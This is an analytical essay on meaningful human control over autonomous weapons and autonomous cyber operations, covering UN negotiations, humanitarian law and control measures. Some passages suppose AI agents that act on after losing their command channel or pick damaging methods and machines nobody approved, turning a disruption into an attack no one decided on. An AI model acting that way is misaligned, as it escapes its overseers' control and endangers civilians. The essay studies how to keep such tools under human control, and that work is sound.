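# Meaningful human control and autonomous cyber operations

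## Human control over weapons and what an autonomous cyber operation is

Meaningful human control is the demand that people know enough about a weapon, and have enough influence over it, to decide on, limit and answer for its use of force. The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapon systems, which select targets and apply force without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, mostly with missiles, drones and armed vehicles in mind. States also act against one another through computer networks, and some of the software they use runs without a person operating it. Whether people can control that software in the sense worked out in Geneva depends on what control requires and what a cyber operation does.

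### The control problem

Unlike a soldier firing a rifle, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the exact target, time or place of an attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes this to the fact that the weapon is triggered by its surroundings. The weapon's makers or users set a target profile beforehand, a set of technical characteristics that makes the system treat something as a target, and the weapon then strikes whatever its sensors match to that profile. For example, the operator of a munition that circles over an area until it detects the signal of an air-defence radar knows that it should hit a radar, but not which radar, when, or what will be next to it.

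On this account, autonomy puts distance in time, space and understanding between people's decision and its consequences, but never removes people from the decision altogether. That distance matters legally because international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places its duties on people. Three of its rules apply to every attack. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians as far as feasible, and call the attack off if it proves unlawful. IHL defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in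 offence or defence, but which cyber operations count as attacks is disputed.

Each rule requires a judgement about particular circumstances, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement before knowing what the circumstances will be.

### From a phrase to a list of elements

Article 36, a British non-profit organisation that scrutinises the development and use of weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". *Key elements of meaningful human control*, its background paper for the UN meeting of experts in April 2016, bases the demand for such control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantial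 sense. The word "meaningful" marks the threshold between this nominal control and substantial control. Critics complained that the word was vague. Article 36 largely agreed, but said that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody specified what the control consists of.

Its own answer has four elements. First, the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that it responds as people expect, seldom fails, does no damage when it fails, and makes sense to the people who use it. Second, the user should have accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. Third, human judgement and action should be timely, and timely intervention should be possible afterwards. Fourth, a framework of accountability should cover the commander, the people who build and maintain the technology, and those who supply the information.

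The paper's most useful reasoning is about predictability, which it treats as partly a property of the device but more fundamentally a property of the device in a given setting. From this it derives the rule of thumb that, between equally complex settings, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation always mean less control, because people and objects come and go, the commander's intentions may change, and information goes out of date. The settings must be equally complex because a wide stretch of open sea may be easier to understand than a small patch of land. The same reasoning explains the words "individual attacks". Article 36 feared that autonomy would broaden the notion of an attack until one legal judgement covered a whole campaign, including many strikes that nobody had assessed.

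Four years later Boulanin and colleagues sorted the practical measures into three types:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict the type of target and the task, set limits in time and space, constrain the effects, and provide for deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms.
- Controls on the environment keep civilians and the weapon apart, for instance by using it only where no civilians are present or by excluding them for the duration.
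- Controls through human–machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and step in where necessary.

How much of each a given weapon needs depends on a two-part test. First, the user, meaning anyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack with the system, must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in that attack and able to limit them as IHL requires. Second, people must keep their role in the decision to use force in a specific attack, however sophisticated the technology. An attack can meet one requirement but not the other, since a user could approve a very predictable weapon's strikes without thinking about them, or deliberate at length over a weapon whose effects nobody can foresee.

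Boulanin and colleagues describe the measures as ways to reduce unpredictability or at least to compensate for it. A user who cannot know which object a weapon will strike can compensate by limiting the objects it might strike, for example by confining it to a small area for an hour with no civilians present. Where such limits do not hold, the user has to know much more about what the weapon will do.

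The ICRC (2021) built on this work in its position on autonomous weapon systems and turned the measures into proposals for law. It asked states to rule out unpredictable systems, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and to rule out the use of autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed a combination of limits that would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, restrict use to places without civilians, and limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of use. It also proposed human supervision, with the means to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

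Government experts have since drafted their own version in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The December version of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) defines such a system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition still applies if an operator has set the target parameters or if the system only damages objects. The proposed control measures include limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Another measure would bar the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention,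 including through machine learning on the spot.

| Concern | Article 36, 2016 | Boulanin and colleagues, 2020 | ICRC, 2021 | GGE on LAWS, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Predictable, reliable technology | Reasonable certainty about effects | No unpredictable systems | No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited |
| Target | Human judgement on each specific objective | Limits on type of target and task | No people; only objectives military by nature | Limits on types of targets; military objects only |
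| Place and duration | Larger area and longer time reduce control | Limits in time and space; control of the environment | Limits on area, duration and scale; no civilians present | Limits on area, duration and number of engagements |
| Understanding | Accurate information; transparent technology | Implied by the certainty test | Effects that people can understand and explain | Training, instructions, clear interfaces |
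| Intervention | Potential for timely intervention | Supervision, intervention, deactivation | Supervision, timely intervention, deactivation | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruct or self-deactivation |
| Accountability | A framework of its own | No separate control measure | No separate limit | Responsible chain of command |

The lists overlap a great deal, even though a campaigning organisation, two research and humanitarian bodies and a group of governments drew them up. They differ most in where they place understanding, which has its own heading in 2016 but is included in other requirements in 2020. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) still described users' functional understanding of a system as a key component of meaningful human control.

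The ICRC has kept nearly all of its 2021 position. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on a draft report from July, urges states to retain the ban on systems whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, the detailed measures for human judgement and control, and the requirements for realistic testing. It also asks for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and for states to add two of the ICRC's older limits that were missing from the draft. One is the ban on targeting people. The ICRC had also defended this ban in a position paper of December 2025, because it could hardly envisage a realistic combat situation in which such use would carry no significant risk of violations.

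The other is the restriction to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Earlier versions of the experts' text included it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that becomes a military objective while soldiers travel in it. If they get off before the weapon arrives, the bus is civilian again. A tank does not change status in this way, so the attackers' judgement at launch is more likely to hold at impact.

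### Where the UN talks stand

None of these lists is binding. Governments disagree about whether "control" adds anything to existing law. In remarks on the expert group's final report, recorded in a UN transcript, Türkiye said that it views the references to control and human judgement as creating no new legal standard.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the group adopted that report on 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text understated the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The decision on whether to negotiate lay with the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations there. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots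 agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the CCW, which has 128 parties, decides by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement.

The conference agreed to a weaker mandate in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft at about two in the morning was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but ABC News also reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 with no commitment to binding rules. Around 100 nations had backed the move towards regulation,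 according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

The elements of control will remain proposals for at least two more years. They have wide but not universal support, and they are still the most developed account of what control over an autonomous weapon would involve.

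### Elements drafted for physical weapons

The lists developed around physical weapons that move through space and explode, partly because the CCW deals with conventional weapons and each of its five existing protocols covers a particular kind. To explain what a user should know about a weapon, Article 36 contrasts a large blast and fragmentation radius with a narrow projectile, and it compares land, air and sea environments. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the UN's disarmament research institute uses the same three domains to organise the scenarios in its field manual on autonomous weapons and IHL.

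Some of the elements depend on unstated physical facts. Distance separates a weapon from the civilians outside its perimeter. A munition destroys itself when it works, so a commander can cap the number of engagements partly by limiting how many munitions are loaded. A warship is recognisable by its appearance. In a network, two machines on different continents may be close together for practical purposes, a program can copy itself, and a military server may be the same model, running the same software, as one in a hospital.

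The elements may still work for software. Boulanin and colleagues chose "human control" as their starting point because it does not depend on a particular technology, and they expected their three types of measure to fit future systems. The UN draft definition does not mention software that acts on its own, but its wording does not clearly exclude it. A limit on "geographical scope" is meant to keep effects away from people and things the user has not considered, and another measure might do this where geography does not. Finding such a measure requires some idea of how an operation runs.

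### The stages of a cyber operation

Operators usually begin with reconnaissance, finding out which machines a network contains, what software those machines run, who uses them and how they connect. They then gain access to a first machine, for example by exploiting a flaw in its software, using a stolen password or deceiving an employee. Next, they install an implant, which is hidden software that keeps the access open or waits for instructions, and they communicate with it over a command channel.

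The first machine the operators get into is seldom the one they want, so they move from it to others until they reach their target. The payload, the part of the tool that produces the intended effect, runs last. It may copy files, wipe disks or interfere with equipment in a factory or power station.

Real operations are less orderly, because operators do more reconnaissance after every move and may stay in a network for a long time before they use a payload, if they ever use one. The purpose of an implant is also harder to identify than that of a missile in flight. The earlier stages of an operation look much alike whether the purpose is espionage or sabotage, so an observer who finds an implant often cannot tell which it serves.

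### What autonomy adds

An autonomous cyber capability is software that carries out a task in or through computer networks without real-time human control. The term covers many programs that are not weapons, such as those that map a network or disconnect an infected computer from others. It overlaps with "autonomous weapon system" when the software itself selects the machines it acts on and its effect on them amounts to force.

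Much of this autonomy is old and simple. The Morris worm spread through the early internet in 1988 by finding and entering new machines without anyone choosing them, which is called self-propagation. Such tools follow fixed if-then rules. A scanner works through a range of addresses and records which ones respond. An access tool tries a known weakness wherever it finds the matching software. An implant checks for instructions at set times and goes dormant, or deletes itself, if none arrive. A payload can compare its surroundings with a target profile and act only if they match. The payload of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, worked this way.

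An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions towards a given goal. It carries out the same stages differently. In reconnaissance, it can interpret what it finds to choose where to look next. If one way in fails, it can try another that its operators never listed. If it loses its command channel, it can continue the task, whereas a simpler implant could only follow the instructions its programmers wrote for that event. When moving through the network, it can choose a route based on its own picture of the network. With enough latitude, it can also decide which machine best serves the goal and what to do to it. Under the lists of elements, those are the choices it matters most to keep with people.

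A user can know less beforehand about what an agent will do than about what a tool with a fixed rule will do. With a fixed rule, a competent reviewer can in principle read the conditions under which the tool acts, but doesn't know which machines will meet them. The radar-hunting munition raises the same problem, because its surroundings determine when it strikes. An agent also has this problem, and in addition no line of its code states what it will do in a given situation, and the same instruction may produce different steps on different occasions. In Article 36's terms, the technology is then less predictable as well as the setting. The GGE on LAWS measure against systems that alter their own mission parameters also becomes hard to apply, because an agent that pursues its original goal in a way nobody foresaw has arguably altered nothing, even though it has extended the operation to machines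 that its user never considered.

Agents could also help with control in some respects. A fixed rule cannot account for a matching machine belonging to a clinic unless the rule's author thought of clinics. An agent might detect this and either stop or refer the decision to a person. How far anyone should rely on that depends on how such systems behave in unfamiliar networks.

An operation can be only partly autonomous. Operators can let a tool spread by itself but hold back the payload until they send a command. They may then not know how many machines the tool has reached. Operators can also direct every move by hand and set the payload to trigger on a condition, perhaps because the target machine has no outside connection. In that case, they know where the tool is but not when it will act.

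## Whether the law of armed conflict requires human control over a cyber operation

No treaty on the conduct of hostilities contains a general requirement of human control over weapons. Anyone who argues that the law already requires it must rely on the rules on attacks, above all Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I, which sets out the precautions an attacker must take. For a cyber operation, they must show that the operation counts as an attack, since most of these rules apply only to attacks, and that the rules require a person's judgement as well as a lawful result. Lawyers dispute both points. The argument also assumes an armed conflict, because the law of armed conflict does not govern operations between states at peace.

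### When a cyber operation is an attack

The Protocol defines an attack as an act of violence, a definition written long before states could break machines by sending them data. Lawyers now mostly agree that an operation can count as violent because of its consequences. Using software to make a generator shake itself to pieces is an attack, and so is using software that the user expects to injure people. Copying files is not an attack. Lawyers disagree about operations that stop a machine from working without breaking it, or that erase its data.

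The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which experts convened by a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia set out how international law applies to cyber operations, records several views on whether loss of function counts as damage. Most of the experts thought it does if someone has to replace physical parts to restore function. Some also included cases where someone has to reinstall the operating system, and others thought it enough that the machine no longer works, whatever the cause. Governments also disagree. France counts an operation as an attack if the targeted equipment stops providing its service, even temporarily, while Israel requires expected death, injury or physical damage. The ICRC considers an operation designed to disable a computer or network during an armed conflict to be an attack.

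Data raises a separate problem because the rules protect civilian "objects", and data may not count as one. Most of the Tallinn experts held that data is intangible and therefore not an object, so erasing it is an attack only if something breaks or stops working as a result. The ICRC argues that this would leave essential civilian records, such as medical and tax data, unprotected, even though losing them could hurt civilians more than the destruction of a building.

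Suppose a tool moves through a power company's network and wipes every office computer it finds, and technicians can restore them from backups within a day. On the narrowest reading, this is not an attack, so the targeting rules do not require anyone to verify that each computer is a military objective or to weigh the harm to customers. On the French reading, they probably do. An AI agent complicates this because it may choose the effect as well as the machine. Operators who tell an agent to disrupt a network for an afternoon may think they are staying below the threshold for an attack, but if the agent picks a method that ruins the equipment, the operation becomes an attack that nobody decided to launch.

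Cyber operations below the threshold of an attack still have legal limits. Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, and the 1987 commentary defines such operations to include any activity that armed forces carry out with a view to combat. The Tallinn experts agreed unanimously that this duty, including the need for situational awareness, continues throughout a cyber operation and not only during preparation. The legal scholar Heather Harrison Dinniss gives the example of software that corrupts the training data of an enemy's AI system. Such an operation would be impermissible if it made the enemy's system indiscriminate, even though the harm would come later and through the enemy's own weapon.

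The duty of constant care does not specify who, or what, must be aware. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the duty applies fully to autonomous cyber operations and that military operators must ensure that the system itself can exercise that care. Other lawyers infer that commanders must oversee the tool and be able to control it when it might cause unintended harm to civilians. The Protocol's wording does not establish either reading. However, awareness that exists only inside a tool with no working command channel is of little use to the people who owe the duty, because they cannot act on it.

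### Whether the rules need a human judge

The case for human judgement rests on the kinds of decision the rules require. To decide whether civilian harm would be "excessive", somebody has to compare deaths or lost services with a military gain, and the two have no common unit. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that they are. In 2019 the ICRC concluded that those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make these judgements themselves, in the particular context. It expressly applied this to AI in cyber weapons, saying that such weapons must be designed and used so that combatants can still make these judgements.

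Jensen, an American law professor who helped to write the Tallinn Manual, finds no requirement for human control in current law, partly because states disagree about it. Greece and Germany have said that IHL requires a degree of human control over selecting and engaging targets. The United States rejects this. Paul Ney, then general counsel of its Department of Defense, said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of implementing the rules but should not be "an end in itself". Jensen reasons that without consensus there is no binding prohibition. The outcome of the UN talks in November 2026 has not changed that.

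In the rest of the argument, Jensen goes through Article 57 clause by clause and reads it as requiring an analysis, but not requiring a human to perform it.

The detailed precautions bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen reads this phrase as spreading responsibility across the chain of command. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland complained that the wording could burden junior officers with their superiors' duties, and several other delegations agreed. Jensen also borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot attacks a position hidden by bad weather. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target. The pilot relies on that review, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and does no legal analysis. If this is lawful, the law cannot require the person who releases a weapon to judge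 the target personally.

In a cyber operation, different people may build the tool, map the network, install the software and run it, while commanders without technical training decide whether to use it. The Tallinn Manual accepts that the person who delivers a cyber weapon may not know what the target is, and limits that person's duty to verify the target to what is feasible in the circumstances.

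On distinction, Jensen says that whether software can tell a military objective from a civilian object depends on its abilities, and that no rule treats it as incapable in advance. On proportionality, he cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the usual standard of the "reasonable military commander" is a product of history and could adapt to a machine. Because an attack that turns out to be unlawful must be cancelled, an autonomous cyber system must be designed so that it can stop on evidence it gathers itself or receives from outside. Article 57(3), which requires an attacker choosing between similar objectives to take the one least dangerous to civilians, might even favour machines that can compare more options. Jensen wants the law to demand the "best application possible" of the rules, whether a human or a machine achieves it.

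The argument about Article 57 works against the strict view that a person must approve each target at the moment of attack, since artillery crews have never worked that way. The argument is weaker against the ICRC's claim that people must make the judgement at some point. Jensen himself relies on human planners and commanders to show that autonomous weapons leave no gap in accountability. If those people have to answer for the attack, they need enough information to verify the target and weigh the harm, which requires human judgement at the planning stage. The remaining disagreement is whether they may judge a class of targets in advance or must consider each one.

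Jensen also makes the answer depend on whether a system can in fact apply the rules. He quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that anyone can teach proportionality to a machine by example, because the legal terms are vague, perhaps deliberately, and a learning system needs precisely labelled cases. Jensen answers that limits of technology are not legal obstacles. That is correct, but until a state can show that its tool weighs civilian harm adequately, it still has to leave the weighing to people or avoid situations that call for it. Jensen's article excludes what it calls "cognitive" systems but covers those that use machine learning to adjust their decisions. It is unclear which group today's AI agents belong to.

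There is less evidence of states' views on software than on missiles. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the UN's expert groups on cyber security were small and closed to observers, and did not discuss meaningful human control. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, describe the debates on cyber security and autonomous weapons as separate, with autonomous cyber weapons "studiously avoided" in the latter. Few states, then, had said in either forum what control a cyber tool requires. Their silence supports Jensen's claim that no special rule exists, but it is weak evidence of how they read the general rules.

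### Whether software can itself be the control

Tim McFarland, a researcher on the law of autonomous weapons, questions the contrast between human and machine decisions. In a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, he points out that the software governing an autonomous weapon carries out a decision process specified by the people who wrote it. A commander deciding whether to use the weapon is therefore choosing between a human decision made live and one made earlier and encoded. Encoding changes the character of the decision, which can become broader and more like a policy that the software applies to individual targets.

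McFarland defines meaningful human control as the human or technical measures that ensure an operation meets the commander's intent and all legal and ethical constraints. Commanders may use autonomous functions only to the extent that someone can show the functions allow the operation to meet those constraints, which may or may not require a person to supervise. McFarland's post concerns autonomous weapons in general, but the definition suits cyber tools because they consist of encoded instructions and often run where live supervision is impossible. A well-tested rule that confines a payload to one type of military equipment would count as control, while an operator who approves prompts without understanding them would add little.

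One reader of the post accepted that programmers control a learning system up to the point where it learns something, but could not see how they could control what it does afterwards. According to a reply under the post, developers would have to constrain the range of behaviour the system could learn and verify the result as they would any other program. The reply left open whether they must anticipate every change or only keep behaviour within acceptable limits, and whether each significant new behaviour needs a fresh legal review. Another reader doubted that a programmer's choice of software design amounts to a judgement that a particular object is a military objective.

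Both objections are stronger for AI agents, because nobody writes out their behaviour step by step and "human-specified decision process" therefore describes them only loosely. The definition can still apply, since it requires assurance about outcomes regardless of who wrote the code, but it then requires a great deal of assurance. A commander who cannot show that an agent will stay within legal limits in the network where it is operating does not have control in McFarland's sense, however carefully the developers worked.

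McFarland separates the legal question from moral reasons for keeping people involved, such as the dignity of those under attack. If those reasons are persuasive, they would justify a minimum of human involvement as an independent requirement. They seem weaker for an attack that only disables servers than for one that kills, although a cyber operation can also affect people.

### How much control, and when

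On a middle view, Jensen is right that IHL sets no fixed quota of human involvement, but its rules still make human control necessary in most real cases. Software can recognise a distinctive target in an uncluttered setting, as Stuxnet recognised a particular kind of industrial controller inside an isolated network. On the internet, however, military and civilian users share infrastructure and conditions change, so the important questions are who depends on a machine today and what will happen to them if it stops.

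The degree of human control should vary with the tool, the task and the environment. A tool with fixed instructions needs less supervision than one that adapts. When people have planned an attack and validated its target, they still have to resolve any doubts about the target, update the proportionality assessment if circumstances change, and stop the attack if necessary. An unplanned attack, such as a defensive system striking back at an intruder, needs human control throughout. A tool also needs less supervision in a quiet, well-mapped network than in a busy one. Operators have to understand the tool they are supervising, because those who do not tend to trust its output over their own judgement.

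A person may be unable to follow a cyber operation that finishes in seconds, and IHL requires precautions only where they are feasible, meaning practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. An operation's speed may therefore reduce the precautions required, but it does not excuse an attack on civilians or one expected to cause excessive harm. A commander who cannot supervise a tool, and has no other way of keeping it within those prohibitions, must not use it.

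Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, looks for such other ways. He accepts that speed may require software to make and execute decisions without prior human approval, chiefly in responses to an incursion. He also considers this software seriously flawed. It lacks contextual judgement, small changes in its inputs can produce arbitrary changes in its outputs, and its reasoning may be impossible to explain. States should compensate with four kinds of precaution:

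- Reconnaissance maps an adversary's network in advance, because there may be no time once an incursion begins.
- Coordination makes the software rely on more than one algorithm, machine or sensor, often with a separate system watching the main one.
- Repair helps to undo unnecessary damage afterwards, for example by supplying a software patch to third parties.
- Review has planners regularly examine how the software performs in the field.

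Margulies argues that these four measures would satisfy the rule on precautions in armed conflict, but concedes that they will not ensure proportionality in every case. None of them requires a person to approve each target, so people exercise their judgement before and after the attack instead. Margulies considers cyber espionage for reconnaissance not only permitted but required where it is feasible, which is an odd consequence. Repair is harder to fit into the law. He thinks that patching should reduce the harm that counts against an attack, but proportionality concerns the harm expected when the attacker decides to attack. A patch can therefore count only if the attacker already has it ready and can expect the victims to install it, and the victims have good reason to distrust software from their attacker.

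Other proposals build the limits into the tool. Perez argues that some of the constraints proposed for autonomous weapons, such as target profiles and abort mechanisms, extend easily to cyber tools. Coco and Dias propose that AI systems deactivate after a set time or when a critical safety feature degrades, let operators take over safely, prioritize especially reliable data, and act only above a minimum level of accuracy.

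Such constraints fit a broader argument from due diligence, a standard of care that obliges a state to make every reasonable effort without guaranteeing the result. States owe this care in several IHL duties, including the duty to ensure respect for the law, the legal review of new weapons and the duty to take feasible precautions. The care has to extend over a tool's whole life, from development to use, and built-in limits are one way to exercise it. But the same argument holds that they can replace real-time human control only in a narrow set of cases, illustrated by an attack that meets all these conditions:

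- People have chosen and validated a military target beforehand, and technical data identify it easily.
- The target has no connection at all to civilian infrastructure.
- The environment is static and predictable, and the attacker can exclude with certainty the presence of civilians or civilian objects and any adverse effect on them.
- The tool is not unpredictable, unreliable or unexplainable.
- Any expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage.
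- The tool suspends or aborts the attack in case of doubt.

These conditions are stricter than the law. Article 57 requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, and the proportionality rule allows some expected civilian harm. An attack that meets all the conditions would very probably be lawful, but one that misses a condition is not unlawful for that reason alone. The conditions also overlap. Once an attacker has ruled out every effect on civilians, there is no civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. The weighing matters only when the attacker is no longer certain, and by then, according to the argument, a person should be back in control.

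The last condition is harder for software to meet than it appears, because a fixed rule has no way to flag doubt about a civilian machine that matches its target profile. Some authors think that Stuxnet, which had a strict target profile and an expiry date of 24 June 2012, would have fallen within the narrow case if there had been an armed conflict. That assessment fits the payload better than the worm as a whole, which also spread to computers far outside the plant.

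### What governments have put into policy

The best-known national policy on autonomous weapons, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, excludes cyber tools. The original directive (Department of Defense, 2012) excluded autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023 and excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The directive covers force that is non-lethal or non-kinetic, so the exclusion does not rest on a general distinction between physical and other kinds of force.

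The directive requires the weapons it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A system must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with their intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive imposes none of these requirements on cyber tools, although the law of war and other American policies still apply to them.

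The recorded reasons for leaving cyber out of the directive are practical. Vignard reports, from people familiar with the 2012 text, that its drafters excluded cyber because its special issues would have delayed a directive the department urgently needed for robotic systems. Liivoja and Väljataga also cite lack of time and the risk of complicating an already difficult subject. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, gave a different reason in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). He said that several other policies already governed cyber systems, so the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement "at this time". None of these reasons is that cyber tools need less human judgement than other weapons, so the exclusion is poor evidence of an American legal view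 that they do.

Britain has described human control broadly enough that it could cover software. In a 2019 statement to the UN talks, which Jensen quotes, it said that human control comes from many safeguards acting together over a weapon's development and use, and that direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable. Britain's National Cyber Force, a joint military and intelligence organisation that conducts offensive operations, published principles in 2023 under which operations should be accountable, precise and calibrated. Precision and calibration concern an operation's effects. A commander could achieve both by choosing each machine personally or by testing and constraining a tool that chooses machines itself. Accountability requires that somebody can answer for the operation, but it does not specify when that person must decide.

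## The point in an operation at which human control is assessed

A crew that fires a guided missile usually chooses the target, releases the weapon and begins the attack within a short time, so anyone assessing human control can examine that period. In a cyber operation, these steps may be months or years apart and involve different people. One team may enter the network, another may write the payload, and officials who have met neither team may decide whether to use it. People may control a tool well when they release it but have little or no control over it by the time it acts.

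### Weapon phases and cyber stages

In 2018 the UN expert group divided the life of an autonomous weapon into phases, numbered 0 to 5, and Boulanin and colleagues adopted the scheme. They consider the use phase the most important because the weapon acts by itself only then, so they object to treating the phases as a sequence of equally important steps. They therefore start with a specific attack, work out what the user must know and be able to do in it, and use this to determine what designers, testers and legal reviewers must provide.

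The method works only if people can tell when the use phase begins. In a cyber operation they often cannot, because the phases overlap:

| Phase | Physical weapon | Cyber operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Study | Planners set the technical requirements | Planners may need access to the target's network to learn what the tool must do |
| 1. Research and development | Engineers fix the weapon's characteristics | Developers may adapt the tool to one network that operators have already entered |
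| 2. Acquisition | Testers and lawyers examine the weapon | Testers work on a model of a network whose owners keep changing the original |
| 3. Deployment | Forces train, plan the mission and set target profiles | Operators may already have an implant in place |
| 4. Use | Runs from activation until the attack ends or someone stops it | Could begin at release, at an onward move or when the payload acts |
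| 5. Post-use | Users assess the effects and draw lessons | The implant may stay in place and serve the next operation |

A missile normally stays in its own side's possession through phases 0 to 3. A team planning a cyber tool, however, may need to know which version of a program a power company's controllers run, and may be able to learn this only from inside the company's network. The team's operators are then inside the adversary's systems during the equivalent of a missile's study phase.

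Software can also return to an earlier phase after deployment. For example, operators can send a new payload to an implant that has been on a machine for a year. The tool on that machine is then no longer the one that lawyers reviewed, although nobody has entered the network again.

### Access gained before any decision to attack

States gain access early because they cannot count on gaining it in a crisis. By early 2024, Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American agencies attribute to the Chinese state, had maintained access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure in a future conflict.

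An implant that copies documents may later deliver a disk-wiping payload, depending on what its operators send it. An official who approves an entry for spying therefore also creates an option for sabotage, perhaps without considering it. The official could hardly assess that option properly anyway, because in peacetime there is no plan of attack from which to estimate civilian harm or military advantage.

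The facts behind an approval also go out of date. Suppose operators place an implant on a port's server because the navy uses it to book supplies. Four years later, the navy may have moved its bookings elsewhere, and the port may run its passenger ferries from the same server. The implant still works, but the people who approved it never considered the ferries.

Installing an implant may itself begin an attack, depending on what the implant can do. Boulanin and colleagues hold that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the user activates it. From then on, any person or object in the area of operations that fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors have not yet detected it. They cite a 1982 survey in which members of a society of military lawyers generally felt that a laid mine amounts to an attack once it directly endangers a person. On a rival view, the attack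 begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target.

By the activation test, an implant that can only collect and report information does not begin an attack, since nothing it finds is in danger of damage. A self-propagating tool with a destructive payload that acts on a condition does begin one, because it endangers every matching machine it might reach. If operators hold the payload back until they send a command, the attack most plausibly begins with the command. (All of this assumes that the damage is serious enough to count as an attack, which lawyers dispute.)

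How long people's duties last depends on when the attack is considered to begin. If it begins when the software is activated and continues until the last copy stops, the duty to cancel an unlawful attack may last for months, and users have to stay informed throughout. If it begins when the software finds a match, it may be over within a second, and people will have made all their decisions before it starts.

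### What people can know and change at each point

Designers can change almost anything about a tool, but they know the least about the eventual attack. They know which rules the tool follows, how it performed in tests and what types of machine would match its target profile, but not when the attack will happen, which machines it will affect or who will depend on those machines. The ICRC has argued, in a statement that Boulanin and colleagues quote, that control at the development stage alone will not ensure lawful use because real environments vary too much. Designers can know even less about the attack when the tool is an AI agent, since a commercial company may have built the underlying model for entirely different customers.

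Once operators gain access to the first machine, they learn some facts that the designers had to assume, such as what software it runs and who uses it. They can still withdraw before they install anything. They often do not know what lies beyond that machine, and they may not know the operation's final purpose because their superiors have not settled it. At this stage, people mainly decide whose systems to enter.

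Release is the moment when operators let the tool act without further instructions. By then they may have a map of the network, a tested version of the tool and a defined task. They can still narrow the target profile, limit how long the tool runs or call the operation off. Afterwards, they can influence the tool only through a command channel. If there is none, release is the last human decision, and whether it was sound depends on the planning assumptions remaining true until the tool acts.

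A person who has to send the command that triggers the payload is in the best position to apply the targeting rules. They can check which machines hold the tool, what those machines do now and whether disabling them would still bring a military advantage. However, one command may affect ten thousand machines, which is too many for anyone to examine individually. Article 36 insisted on control over individual attacks because of the same concern. The command also comes too late to prevent any harm that the tool has already done by spreading. If a condition triggers the payload instead, people get no new information at that moment and cannot change what happens.

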